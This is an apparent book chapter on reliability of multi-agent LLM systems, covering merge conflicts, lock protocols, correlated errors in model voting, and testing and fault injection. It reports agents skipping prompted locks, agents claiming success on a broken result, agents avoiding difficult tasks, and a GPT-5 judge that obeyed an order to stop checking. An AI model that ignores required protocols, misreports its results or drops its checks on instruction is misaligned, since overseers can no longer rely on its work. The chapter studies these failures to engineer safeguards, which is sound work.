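*AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) distinguishes three layers of conflict between code changes. In a textual conflict, the only kind Git detects, the changes overlap and the merge fails. In a build conflict, the changes merge but the result doesn't compile or fails automatic code analysis. In a semantic conflict, the result compiles, but one change relies on an assumption that the other has made false.

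Mraz and colleagues give an example from Django, a web framework. One agent finds no code that uses the attribute `providing_args` and deletes its definition. At the same time, another agent sees the definition and adds code that uses it. The agents edit different files, so the merge succeeds, but the new code uses an attribute that no longer exists. Databases have the same problem, called *write skew*, when two transactions each rely on something the other is changing.

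It is hard to know how common such conflicts are. Xia, Wu and Park (*Passes Alone, Fails Together*, 2026) ran the same tests on each change alone and on the combination, counting only failures that the combination introduced. They found one such failure in 834 runs on 417 pairs of accepted Django changes, but found failures in 97% of runs on tasks they constructed around 12 real Django helper functions. Neither figure is an estimate for unsupervised agents, because reviewers had already checked the accepted changes and may have resolved most conflicts, while the constructed tasks were designed to produce them.

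Telling agents about each other's work helps more than improving how it is merged afterwards. In the constructed tasks, a message describing the other agent's finished change rescued 82% of runs. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) reports a similar pattern for Claude Opus 4.8. On the harder of two sets of scenarios, pairs of agents unaware of each other passed 14% with an ordinary Git merge and 16% when another model did the merging. Pairs passed 50% with the Git merge in a condition labelled "Comm-Oracle", presumably an idealised form of communication. Lyu and colleagues suggest this is because a model that merges finished code has to reconstruct why each author wrote it that way, and usually can't.

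Branches are not available for live systems. Lyu and colleagues ran two agents on a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines that runs a company's services. Agent A had to repair services running a faulty version of their software, and agent B had to create a *canary*, a trial copy of one service.

| Time | Action |
|---|---|
| Start | A lists the services that need repair |
| 4.5 s | B reads the software version of one faulty service |
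| 6.1 s | B creates the canary with that version |
| 8.2 s | A repairs the services on its list |

Both agents reported success, but the canary still ran the faulty version. Running the agents one after the other, in either order, would have given the correct result. The failure happened because B relied on something it had read before A changed it. The common precaution of giving each agent its own files or objects to change would not have prevented this, because the agents never changed the same object.

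### Rules that agents skip

In the first system Lin describes, agents claimed tasks in a shared file protected by a lock. Some held the lock too long or failed to release it. Others tried to take a lock they already had, or edited the file without taking the lock.

Conventional programs contain such bugs too, but once a programmer adds the missing lock, the program takes it from then on. A model told in its prompt to take the lock may do so in one run and skip it in the next.

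The remedy is to block any write that skips the lock or version check. Chroma's system automatically locks a page when an agent first reads it. Lyu and colleagues send every tool call through a software layer between the agents and the outside world, and the model fills in only certain fields. These safeguards work only if agents have no other way to reach the data, such as an unrestricted command line.

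Lin concludes that prompts matter more than the harness or the model. That may be true of how agents divide work. After the switch to version checks, for example, agents still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, which no check on writes would solve. But a version check rejects an outdated write regardless of the prompt.

### Messages in prose

Conventional programs exchange messages in a fixed format, so the receiver can reject a message with a missing field. Agents mostly write to each other in prose. *CooperBench* (2026), a test of cooperation between coding agents, instructs them to tell each other which lines of a file they will edit and to send a summary before they finish. A harness could turn these instructions into required fields, but the fields alone wouldn't show whether the summary was accurate.

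*Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether teams of agents can solve a problem when each agent holds only part of the data. The 30 tasks include finding the largest of many numbers and sorting a list. A task counts as solved only if every agent submits the correct answer. Each task was run with every combination of three open-weight models, six team sizes from 2 to 100 agents and three ways of communicating, for a total of 1,620 experiments.

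DeepSeek-V3.1 succeeded in 36.9% of them, GPT-OSS-120B in 16.9% and Qwen3-Next in 8.2%. On the hardest tasks, pairs of GPT-OSS-120B agents succeeded 41% of the time, compared with 80% for a single agent given all the data. With 50 agents the figures were 0% and 27%. (The amount of data grew with the team, so the single agent's task became harder too.)

The agents often organised themselves sensibly. To find the largest number, for example, nearly all of them sent their results to one agent. The most common problem was that agents answered before they had enough information, which happened in 37% of the runs analysed. In one run, an agent submitted its answer after contacting only 28 of 100 agents. Agents submitted different answers in 30% of runs, and in 29% they received all the data but still calculated the wrong result. Some runs had more than one of these problems. Liu and colleagues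 conclude that agents exchange information well but fail to combine it. The failure counts in the study don't support Meiklejohn's stronger claim that agents "do all the communication correctly".

Distributed systems usually prevent processes from answering too early with a *barrier*, which makes every process wait until the others have reached the same point. A harness could likewise reject any answer given before all the data has arrived, and ordinary code could compute the final sum. Liu and colleagues recommend checks of this kind but didn't test them. They also didn't test closed models, so the success rates they report may not reflect what the strongest current models can do.

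Debates between agents often go wrong after the agents have seen each other's answers. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* classifies 3,211 debates that ended in a wrong answer and compares them with 500 that ended in a correct one. Reasoning errors were equally common in both groups, at 35%. Agents agreed too early in 71% of the failed debates, compared with 20% of the successful ones, and stuck to a wrong interpretation of the question in 60%, compared with 8%. They failed to recover from mistakes in 94% of the failed debates, but that is partly true by definition, since a group that ends with a wrong answer hasn't corrected it.

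In one study, giving agents better evidence helped more than adding agents to the team. On two sets of questions that require combining several facts, letting agents search for documents cut the failure rate from 75% to 36%. Increasing the team from three agents to seven made no significant difference. The study doesn't cover software development or agents that work through shared files, so its percentages may not apply to them.

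### State footprints

Mraz and colleagues propose recording each task's *state footprint*, meaning everything it reads and writes. This includes the agent's own context and files, the plan kept by the *orchestrator* (the software that assigns the tasks), and outside systems such as databases. Two tasks conflict if one writes something that the other reads or writes. The orchestrator must then order them or have the affected agent revise its work. In the Django example, one agent deletes a definition that the other has read, so their footprints overlap even though they edit different files.

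Mraz and colleagues tested how much such dependencies matter on four coding tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. On a task that removes `providing_args` from Django, agents working one after another succeeded. A parallel plan that followed only the planned order of tasks was about 40% faster but produced broken code. The researchers then gave the failed plan back to the planner to find the missing dependencies, and the revised plan succeeded at 1.23 times the speed of sequential work. This shows that missing dependencies can break a project, but the planner found them only after a failure. The software that would track footprints during a run doesn't exist yet.

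Lyu and colleagues' CoAgent system already does part of this. Each tool declares what it reads and writes, and the system ranks the agents before they start. If an agent changes something that a lower-ranked agent has already read, the system notifies that agent, whose model decides whether the change matters and repairs only the affected steps. In the canary example, B would only have to correct the canary's software version. Notifications never go up the ranking, so the two agents halving each other's numbers would stop after one round. If writes arrive in the wrong order, the system undoes them with a step prepared in advance, then reapplies them.

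On the ten workloads, CoAgent came within 5% of the correctness of agents working in sequence, ran 1.4 times as fast and used about 15% more tokens. Agents without coordination passed 13% of trials. CoAgent's guarantee is weaker than a database's because it depends on the model's judgement. DeepSeek v4 flash, a cheap model, misjudged whether a notification mattered in 5% of trials.

Choosing how much detail a footprint should record is harder. Agents often search a whole project before changing one line, so a footprint that lists files would conflict with almost every other agent's. One that lists functions would raise fewer false alarms but be harder to record. Mraz and colleagues leave this question open.

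### Which remedies carry over

Version checks and fencing tokens carry over as protection against conflicting writes, if the store enforces them. Locks carry over with changes, because the harness has to acquire them, hold them briefly and let them expire.

For *conflicting meanings*, what carries over depends on the cause. If one agent relied on something that another changed, the database approach of tracking reads carries over in modified form, because the harness can record what each agent read and the model can judge whether the change matters. If two agents understood the request differently, as with the lists and dictionaries, no remedy from concurrency control carries over. Neither agent has read anything that the other changed, so their footprints may show no conflict before the merge. Human programming teams have the same problem and rely on written specifications and tests.

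The remedy for *ignored protocols* carries over with changes. The harness or the store has to enforce rules such as locks, because an agent can ignore a lock that exists only as an instruction in its prompt.

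## Redundancy and voting among models

Version checks and fencing tokens protect shared data from conflicting writes, but they don't stop a wrong answer that arrives in the right order. The established protection against wrong answers is redundancy, where several components do the same job and the system uses the majority answer. This works for language models when their errors are random, but much less well when they make the same mistake, as they often do.

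### Replicas and majorities

If the copies of a replicated service can fail only by crashing, any answer that arrives is correct, but if they can also return wrong answers, the system has to compare the replies. A majority vote among three replicas tolerates one wrong reply, and a vote among 2*f* + 1 tolerates *f*, provided that a trusted component collects and counts the votes.

Without a trusted counter, the replicas have to agree on the result among themselves, and the minimum number of replicas rises to 3*f* + 1, as Lamport, Shostak and Pease proved for Byzantine faults. With *n* replicas, each has to decide after *n* − *f* replies, because the *f* faulty ones may never answer. Up to *f* of those replies may still be false, since the missing ones may come from correct but slow machines. The true replies are sure to outnumber the false ones only if *n* − 2*f* is greater than *f*, so *n*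 must be at least 3*f* + 1. With four replicas and one fault, each replica decides after three replies, of which at most one is false.

In most agent systems the harness counts the votes, so 2*f* + 1 agents are enough to outvote *f* faulty ones. The harness must also hold the vote before any agent acts. If three agents each buy the pair of shoes a user asked for, the user gets three pairs. The agents should therefore vote on a proposed tool call, which the harness then sends once.

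Both formulas assume that no more than *f* replicas fail at the same time, which is often reasonable for hardware. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that physical parts wear out independently, but that independence can't be assumed for mistakes in a program's design. Seven copies of one program contain the same bugs, so an input that triggers one of them makes all seven copies fail.

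### What shared errors do to a vote

Suppose three voters each err independently on 10% of inputs, and their wrong answers always match. The majority is wrong if exactly two err (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 2.7%) or all three do (0.1³ = 0.1%), for a total of 2.8%.

Now suppose all three err together on 5% of inputs, perhaps because the question is misleading. To keep each voter's overall rate at 10%, each must err independently on about 5.3% of the remaining inputs. The majority is then wrong on 5% of inputs plus 0.8% from the rest, or 5.8% in total. Extra voters reduce only the 0.8%:

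| Voters | Majority wrong, independent errors | Majority wrong, 5% of inputs fool everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 5.1% |
| 11 | 0.03% | 5.0% |

A developer who tested the voters only one at a time would measure 10% in both cases and could not know which column applied.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Software engineers met this problem when they tried to use voting to guard against bugs. In *N-version programming*, separate teams write programs from the same specification, and a voter compares the outputs. The technique was proposed in 1978, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), and its high cost mostly confined it to safety-critical systems. Models have made programs much cheaper to write, and people are again experimenting with generating many versions.

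Voting among separately written programs relies on the programs failing independently. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested this by running 27 programs, written by different people from one specification, on a million inputs each. If two programs each fail on one input in a thousand and their failures are independent, they should fail together on about one input in a million. The programs failed together often enough to reject independence at the 99% confidence level. Jack Ganssle, who writes about embedded systems, notes that many of the programs failed in the same way on the same input.

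Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson published a reply. The result covers only one programming problem, as they acknowledged. It shows that a designer can't predict how well voting will work by multiplying the versions' failure rates, not that voting is useless. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, add that testing can't justify assuming independent failures in systems that must almost never fail, because joint failures would be too rare to observe.

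### How alike models' errors are

Language models have more in common than those 27 programmers did, since their makers train them on overlapping text with similar methods. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. On the Helm leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

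More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Sharing a company also raised agreement, by 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 on Helm. On Helm, an increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy raised it by more than 5 points. This doesn't prove that strong models reason alike. Kim and colleagues raise the possibility that these models miss only the questions with one especially tempting wrong answer. An error in the answer key would also make every good model look wrong in the same way.

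Designers of a voting system need to know how often models fail on the same question, as well as how often they agree on a wrong answer. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) estimated how often models fail together, using 174,384 votes by 28 models to accept or reject factual claims, solutions to maths problems, computer programs and answers to trick questions.

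In Li and Hai's statistical model, a hidden score determines each AI model's vote on a case. The score combines a part that all models share with a part specific to each model. The *latent correlation* ρ is the fraction of the score's variation that comes from the shared part. For repeated samples from one model, the median ρ was 1.00, so asking the same model three times was almost the same as asking it once. For open-weight models from different families, ρ averaged about 0.6. After adjusting for ability and type of task, they found no clear effect of belonging to the same family.

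They also give a formula for the error that remains with an unlimited number of equally good voters:

error = Φ(−Φ⁻¹(*p*) / √ρ)

Here *p* is each voter's accuracy (above one half) and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With *p* = 0.9 and ρ = 0.6, the remaining error is 4.9%, so even infinitely many such models would remove only about half of a single model's errors. The formula assumes that every pair of models is equally correlated, but real models are not. The estimates also exclude pairs in which one model votes the same way almost every time.

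Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 competition maths problems to 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, to measure how often they all fail at once. All 67 failed on 17 problems, or 5.2% (95% interval 3% to 8%). No vote among them can score above 94.8% on this set, because it can only choose an answer that some model gave. Some of the 17 failures may be due to mistakes in the answer key or the automatic grading. Chen had already found and corrected one grading fault that penalised wordy models.

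He also shows that correlations between pairs of models can't reveal this limit. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise figures predicted that all 67 models would fail together on 2.1% of the problems, less than half the true rate. Question format also mattered. For each of 130 multiple-choice science questions, at least one of 52 models was right. When Chen removed the answer options from 79 such questions, all the models failed on the same 10. Agents mostly do open-ended work, so multiple-choice tests probably make voting look safer than it is.

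### Votes against the best single model

A majority vote can score well below the share of questions that at least one model answers correctly. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. When models failed, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

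Weak voters explain part of such results. Chen tried all 455 groups of three from a set of 15 models. On a hard test, the majority scored on average 10 points below the best member of the group, because two weaker models could outvote a strong one. Among models of similar accuracy, a mixed group of three beat three samples from the best single model by 2.7 points on average. The gain was positive in all 60 ways he divided the samples, but on maths it was smaller and not statistically significant.

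*SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models that judge whether answers are correct, found almost no gain from voting, even among good judges. The best of ten three-judge panels scored 89.61%, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge. By contrast, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that mixed groups of models keep correlation low enough for voting to work in practice, although models trained on overlapping data can't be fully independent.

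These findings are compatible. A developer who already knows which model is best for a task gains little by adding others. Someone who has several equally good models and can't rank them should mix them instead of sampling one repeatedly. Using models from different companies helps because it avoids near-copies, but the models are still far from independent.

### When voters read each other's answers

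Agents can also lose what independence they have by communicating. Suppose three agents would each err independently on 10% of questions, but half the time the other two adopt the first agent's answer. The error rate of their majority vote rises from 2.8% to 6.4%, halfway to a single agent's 10%.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* tested how discussion among agents affects their forecasts, using 100 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. Every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6 with the same tools and no web search. The study scored forecasts by the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. A forecast of 80% for something that happens scores 0.04.

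| How three agents reached a forecast | Average Brier score | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| Answered separately, and a program averaged the results | 0.159 | $0.10 |
| Read each other's answers and revised them | 0.170 | $0.23 |
| Revised until they nearly agreed | 0.181 | $0.10 |

One question was whether the price of crude oil would reach a certain level in April, which it did. The separate agents gave an average probability of 58%, close to the market's 59%, while the debating agents ended at 12% and those seeking agreement at 15%. Another question was whether an actress would be nominated for an Oscar, which she was. The agents seeking agreement started from different forecasts and settled on 35%, while every other arrangement gave at least 83%.

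These are among the questions on which the arrangements differed most, so they illustrate the problem but don't show how common it is. None of the average differences was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, and confirming the poor result for forced agreement would take about 500 questions by the study's estimate. A pipeline of three agents with different jobs scored 0.153, slightly better than separate answers, at more than three times the price.

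No debate in *SLMJury* did better than its strongest member alone. In the study of communication failures described earlier, premature agreement was far more common in failed debates than in successful ones. Discussion can still help if one agent has evidence that the others lack. The harness can keep the agents' initial answers independent and still let them share evidence by collecting every answer before it shows any of them to the group.

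### The case for voting on small steps

The best argument for voting comes from long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps without an error only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37), and 1,000 steps only 0.004% of the time. If three independent voters decide each step by majority, the error per step falls from 1% to 0.03%, and the agent completes 100 steps without an error 97% of the time. If all voters share half of their errors, that success rate is only about 60%, however many voters there are.

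This calculation assumes that one error ruins the whole job and that errors in different steps are unrelated. Agents sometimes notice and repair their mistakes, which makes the true figure better, but an early mistake can cause later ones.

In November 2025, researchers at Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin reported that a system called MAKER had solved the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, with 20 discs. The shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves, and MAKER made all of them without an error. It prompted the model for one move at a time and explained the strategy in each prompt. For each move, it sampled answers until one was a set number of votes ahead of any other, discarding answers that were too long or badly formatted.

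A lead requirement is powerful when errors are random. Suppose the model gives the right move with probability *p* and otherwise always gives the same wrong one. The wrong move reaches a lead of *k* votes first with probability

1 / (1 + (*p* / (1 − *p*))ᵏ)

With *p* = 0.99 and a lead of three, the chance of an error on each move is about one in a million, so a million-move run would contain about one error on average. With a lead of four, the chance falls to about one in 96 million, and the whole run would succeed about 99% of the time.

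Voting makes an error more likely at a step the model usually gets wrong. If the model gives the wrong move in 60% of attempts, then by the same formula, requiring a lead of four votes selects that move 84% of the time, and a longer lead raises that percentage. Voting therefore works only if the right answer is the most common one at every step, which a low average error rate doesn't guarantee.

This also explains why repeated sampling worked for MAKER but achieved almost nothing for Li and Hai. Every move in the puzzle follows the same simple rule, so the remaining errors are mostly slips that a second attempt avoids. A model that has learned a false claim will accept it on every attempt. The puzzle is also unusually easy to divide and check, since each position has one correct next move and answers can be compared by exact match. A conventional program of a few lines can solve it. These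 advantages are missing when an agent has to decide which part of a program to change or what a customer meant.

### The Six Sigma claim

Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026), in *The Six Sigma Agent*, claim similar reliability for office work. They work for Lyzr, a company that sells agent software. Their system divides a job into small steps and gives each step to five inexpensive models. It groups answers with similar meanings and takes the largest group. If the vote is unclear, it requests up to eight more answers. For invoices, support tickets and contracts, they report 3.4 errors per million steps, the target of the Six Sigma method in manufacturing.

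The figure of 3.4 errors per million is calculated rather than measured. An appendix derives it from the formula for independent voters that each err 5% of the time, but the result is off, because 13 such voters would produce about one error per million. Confirming the claim by experiment would take a very large test, since at 3.4 per million an error appears on average once in about 300,000 graded steps.

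The bigger problem is the independence assumption. Patel and colleagues report a correlation of 0.08 between models from different families, which is low, and give their own formula for correlated errors:

error ≤ (1 − ρ) × (error with independent voters) + ρ × (error of one voter)

With ρ = 0.08 and a 5% error rate per voter, adding voters can bring the error rate of the vote down only to about 0.4%, or 4,000 errors per million. Going from five voters to thirteen barely changes the rate, because almost all of it comes from errors the voters share. The paper says the system could tolerate a correlation of about 0.99, but that figure comes from an algebra error. To stay within 3.4 errors per million, 13 voters could tolerate a correlation of only about 0.00005.

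Requesting extra votes doesn't solve this either, because a shared mistake can produce a clear majority. Even with independent errors, four or five of the first five models would be wrong on about 30 steps per million. If their wrong answers match, the published rule accepts that majority immediately.

The system can also make mistakes when matching answers. It compares numerical summaries of their meaning, so it correctly treats "$5M" and "$5,000,000" as the same, but it may also treat two sentences as the same when they differ by one digit in an amount. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that voting fails when a task is ambiguous or when none of the models has the necessary knowledge, both of which are common in office work.

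### Where voting carries over

Majority voting carries over, with changes, to small steps that have a definite answer and where models make random errors. Extracting a total from an invoice is a plausible example. The harness should collect the models' answers separately, compare them in a fixed format and carry out the winning action once. The models should be of similar quality, and the developer should use examples with known answers to measure how often all the models fail on the same one.

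A simple majority is often the wrong threshold. If approving a bad payment does far more harm than delaying a good one, the harness should require more than a simple majority to approve a payment. Li and Hai found that setting the threshold according to the harm from each kind of mistake cut losses by 13% relative to a simple majority, and that also accounting for correlation raised the reduction to 16%.

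Byzantine protocols carry over unchanged to the machines that store and count the votes. But the protocols assume that at most *f* participants fail at once, and this doesn't hold for the models when an input misleads all of them. Voting therefore doesn't protect against shared misconceptions, ambiguous instructions or false information that every agent reads. Those cases need a check that doesn't share the models' mistake, such as a calculation by ordinary code, a record from the bank or a person who knows what the customer wanted.

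## Testing before release

To measure how often an agent fails, a developer must run it on many tasks and judge whether it succeeded at each. Testers of conventional software can often store the correct output once and compare every later run with it. With agents, the correct output may be unknown in advance, and the same request can succeed on one run and fail on the next although nothing has changed. Established methods address both problems, and most work for agents, but a passed test supports a weaker claim about an agent than about an ordinary program.

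### Judging a result without a stored answer

Elaine Weyuker pointed out in 1982 that some programs have no usable test oracle, because they were written to find answers nobody knew. A 2015 survey by Earl Barr and colleagues collects ways around this *oracle problem*. Many are *partial oracles*, checks that can prove some outputs wrong even when nobody knows the right one.

For agents, the simplest check to write is usually a *final-state check*. After a shoe purchase, for example, ordinary code reads the shop's and the card company's records to confirm that there is one order in size 11, one payment and the right address, and that nothing else changed. The check ignores the steps the agent took and the wording of its reply, so it accepts any valid way of doing the job. But it misses damage that the agent repaired before finishing, such as the refunded double charges that LIMBO counted.

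Someone still has to specify the expected state, and they can get it wrong. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because an earlier study had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in the other 24. Agents scored much better on the clean tasks. Their confidence ratings were also more accurate, because agents that were rightly sure of their answers no longer counted as overconfident.

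In a *property-based test*, the developer writes a rule that must hold for every input, and a program generates inputs in search of a violation. The developer doesn't have to specify the expected state for each case. For the shopping agent, one rule might be that the total never exceeds the user's limit. Rules about money are a good place to start because ordinary code can check an amount exactly, and because Rabanser and colleagues found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model in τ-bench.

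When a conventional property test fails, the tool usually simplifies the input step by step to find a small example that still fails. With an agent, a simplified request may pass by luck, so the tool has to run each simplified request several times. Property tests work unchanged on the harness. The tester replaces the model with a generator of random tool calls, some of them malformed or repeated, and checks that the harness never sends a payment twice.

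Finding the rules that a system should follow takes more work for agents than for conventional software. *FLARE* (2026), a testing tool for multi-agent systems, takes these rules from the agents' definitions, which developers spread across prompts, code comments and configuration files. It uses them to build its oracles, the checks that decide whether a test passes. An oracle built from a prompt can't detect a mistake in that prompt.

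### A metamorphic test of a booking agent

*Metamorphic testing* compares runs with each other. The tester changes the input in a way that should have a predictable effect on the output, then checks for that effect. For example, sin(*x*) must equal sin(π − *x*), so a tester can find faults in a sine program without having a table of correct values.

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a good hotel near a conference centre for two nights, at no more than $200 a night. Nobody can say which hotel is correct. The tester sets up a simulated booking site with a fixed list of hotels and runs the request. Then the tester resets the site and runs the request again with one change:

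| Change | What should follow |
|---|---|
| Reword the request without changing its meaning | The agent chooses the same hotel |
| List the same hotels in a different order | The agent chooses the same hotel |
| Add a hotel that costs more, is farther away and has worse ratings than the first choice | The agent doesn't book the new hotel |
| Ask for three nights | If the hotel and nightly rate are the same, the total is 1.5 times as high |
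| Lower the limit to $150 | The room costs at most $150 a night |

The tester compares the booking records rather than the replies, because two correct replies can differ in wording. The agent may also pick different hotels for identical requests, so the tester runs each version 20 times. Suppose the agent books the Station Hotel in 18 of 20 runs with the original list and in 9 of 20 with the list reversed. A difference this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, so the order of the list is affecting the choice. The tester can identify this fault without knowing whether the Station Hotel is a good choice.

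An agent that always books the same bad hotel would pass the first two tests, so metamorphic tests can't replace rules about price, dates and location.

Rabanser and colleagues ran two tests of this kind on 15 models. In one, they had GPT-4o reword each task in five ways. In the other, they changed details of the tools, such as field names and date formats. Most models handled the tool changes almost perfectly, but their sensitivity to rewording varied a lot. Some of that sensitivity may come from rewordings that slightly changed the meaning.

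### How many runs are enough

A *flaky test* passes on some runs and fails on others with the same code. In conventional software, the cause is often a timing problem or a badly written test, and many teams rerun the test until it passes. Doing this with an agent hides the failures the test should measure. An agent that fails half the time will pass at least one of three attempts 87.5% of the time, but its users may get only one attempt.

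It is better to treat each run as a sample. Success rates multiply over independent runs just as they do over the steps of a long task, so an agent that succeeds 90% of the time will succeed eight times in a row 43% of the time (0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43). The same agent could therefore score nearly 100% on a benchmark that requires at least one success in eight attempts and 43% on a benchmark that requires all eight to succeed.

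This calculation needs the success rate on each task, because an average can hide differences between tasks. An agent that always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth also averages 90%, but it completes 90% of the tasks eight times in a row. That agent is easier to use safely, because a developer can identify the tasks it fails and give them to a person.

Rabanser and colleagues ran every task five times and scored *outcome consistency* as the average of (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the success rate on a task. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds four times out of five, and close to 0 if it succeeds about half the time. Consistency was low for all 15 models, even with the temperature set to zero on every model that supports it. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Over 24 months of releases, up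 to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, accuracy rose much faster than overall reliability. The study used one harness for each of its two benchmarks, so a different harness might give different results.

A series of test runs without a failure puts an upper limit on the likely failure rate. If the true failure rate is *q*, the chance of *n* clean runs is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *q* is about 3/*n*, so 300 clean runs show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. Showing that it is below one in a million would take about three million clean runs.

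The bound assumes that the tester drew the 300 requests at random from those the agent will receive. Suppose 2% of real customers write in a language that the test set doesn't include, and the agent always fails them. The test would show no failures, but the true failure rate would be at least 2%.

Repeating a few requests doesn't solve this, because the runs provide little evidence about other requests. Thirty clean runs on each of ten requests also make 300, but if the agent always fails on some requests and never on others, they show only that the share of requests it fails on is below about 26%.

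### What developers test

*An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined samples of test functions from 39 agent frameworks and 439 applications. Over 70% of the testing effort went to deterministic parts such as tools and workflows, and less than 5% to the part in which the model plans. Only about 1% of the tests concerned prompts. In the sample of 382 functions from applications, that is about four functions, so the exact share is uncertain but clearly small.

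Developers mostly adapted familiar kinds of test. In the sampled application tests, 22% checked that a result contained an expected item, which allows more variation than an exact match. Only 1.1% used DeepEval, a tool that uses a model to grade the output.

Hasan and colleagues call the neglect of prompts a blind spot. Their study covers unit tests, though, and developers may evaluate prompts with separate scripts. Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, looked at everything in the code repositories of 157 open-source agent projects:

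| Kind of test in the repository | Projects |
|---|---|
| Conventional tests | 137 (87.3%) |
| Tests of security or safety limits | 95 (60.5%) |
| Evaluations, benchmarks or attack scenarios | 78 (49.7%) |
| Prompt injection or similar attacks | 8 (5.1%) |

About half the projects Dai and colleagues studied have some way of testing what the model does over several steps. Gemini CLI, for instance, has evaluations that check whether the agent picks the expected sequence of tools. The researchers recorded only whether such tests exist, so a project with a single weak test counts.

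*Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) measured how thoroughly ten popular agents are tested. The study focused on harness code that depends on the model's output, such as the code that reads a tool call and decides whether to run it. On average, the tests executed 44% of these lines. The study also used *mutation testing*, in which a tool inserts small faults one at a time (for example, changing "less than" to "at most") and counts how many make a test fail. The tests caught 33.6% of the faults.

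Test coverage was lowest for decisions whose inputs are hardest to specify. In a sample of 700 decisions in this code, tests exercised every outcome for 38% of decisions about tool actions, but for only 18% of those about error recovery and 14% of those about coordinating the agent's work. The weak coverage of error-recovery code is worrying because retries and resumption after a crash depend on that code.

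One agent, Kimi Code, shows that the gap is avoidable. Its tests reached 93% of the lines that depend on model output and caught 71% of the inserted faults. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to reusable helpers that produce valid imitation model replies and realistic sequences of events, so a developer can test a new case without rebuilding the whole setup. They then built a test generator on the same principle. It detected 43 of 250 known bugs, compared with 2 for the best general-purpose generator. It also found 88 previously unknown bugs.

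*Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) likewise replaces the model with scripted replies and checks the recorded trace. This allows many fast tests of individual parts and fewer slow tests with a live model. The evidence for its benefits is limited to case studies. Tests with scripted replies also can't show whether a real model would choose the right action.

### Injecting faults

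Tests in a working environment rarely trigger the code that handles failures, so engineers cause failures on purpose. Conventional tools such as NetEm, described in *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), can drop, delay, duplicate or corrupt network messages. A similar tool for agents, presented in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026), changes model calls, tool calls and messages between agents. It also records matching traces with and without the fault. Testers need several runs of each, because two runs of an agent can differ even without a fault.

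Agents handle ordinary technical faults well when the faults produce error messages. Rabanser and colleagues injected faults such as timeouts and malformed replies with a probability of 20%, and most models scored nearly as well as they did without the faults. But with LIMBO's late commits, an agent can respond sensibly to a timeout and still pay twice.

Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-FIRE*, also injected faults that produce no error message. Besides message storms and message cycles, their 15 fault types include invented facts, lost memory and contradictory instructions. The tool injects them by rewriting prompts, altering an agent's output before anyone receives it, or sending messages to the wrong place. The researchers tested three multi-agent systems with GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3. The score is the share of tasks solved without the fault that the system still solves with it:

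| Fault | System | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated or misdirected messages | MetaGPT | over 93% | over 93% |
| Plan that can't work | MetaGPT | 56% | 44% |
| Invented facts | MetaGPT | 45% | 23% |
| Conflicting roles for one agent | Table-Critic | 79% | 91% |
| Blind trust in another agent | Table-Critic | 6% | 71% |

MetaGPT, the simulated software company, uses ordinary code to remove duplicate messages, which probably explains the result in the first row. The stronger model did better with bad plans and invented facts, but much worse in the last row.

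Table-Critic answers questions about tables. One agent writes an answer, a second judges it, and others revise it if the judge finds an error. To simulate the blind-trust fault, Jia and colleagues instructed the judge to accept the first agent's work without checking, then put errors into that work. With GPT-5, the judge followed the instruction, and the system solved only about 22 of the 348 tasks it had solved before. With DeepSeek-V3, the judge often ignored the instruction, and the system still solved about 221 of the 313 tasks it had solved before.

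The gap is far too large to be chance, although each task ran only once. Jia and colleagues conclude that a more capable model can make a system less robust. That is true for this fault, which is an order to stop checking, but a conventional program would also accept bad data if someone switched off its validation. Relying on a model to disobey such an order would be a poor safeguard, so the essential checks, like locks, belong in ordinary code.

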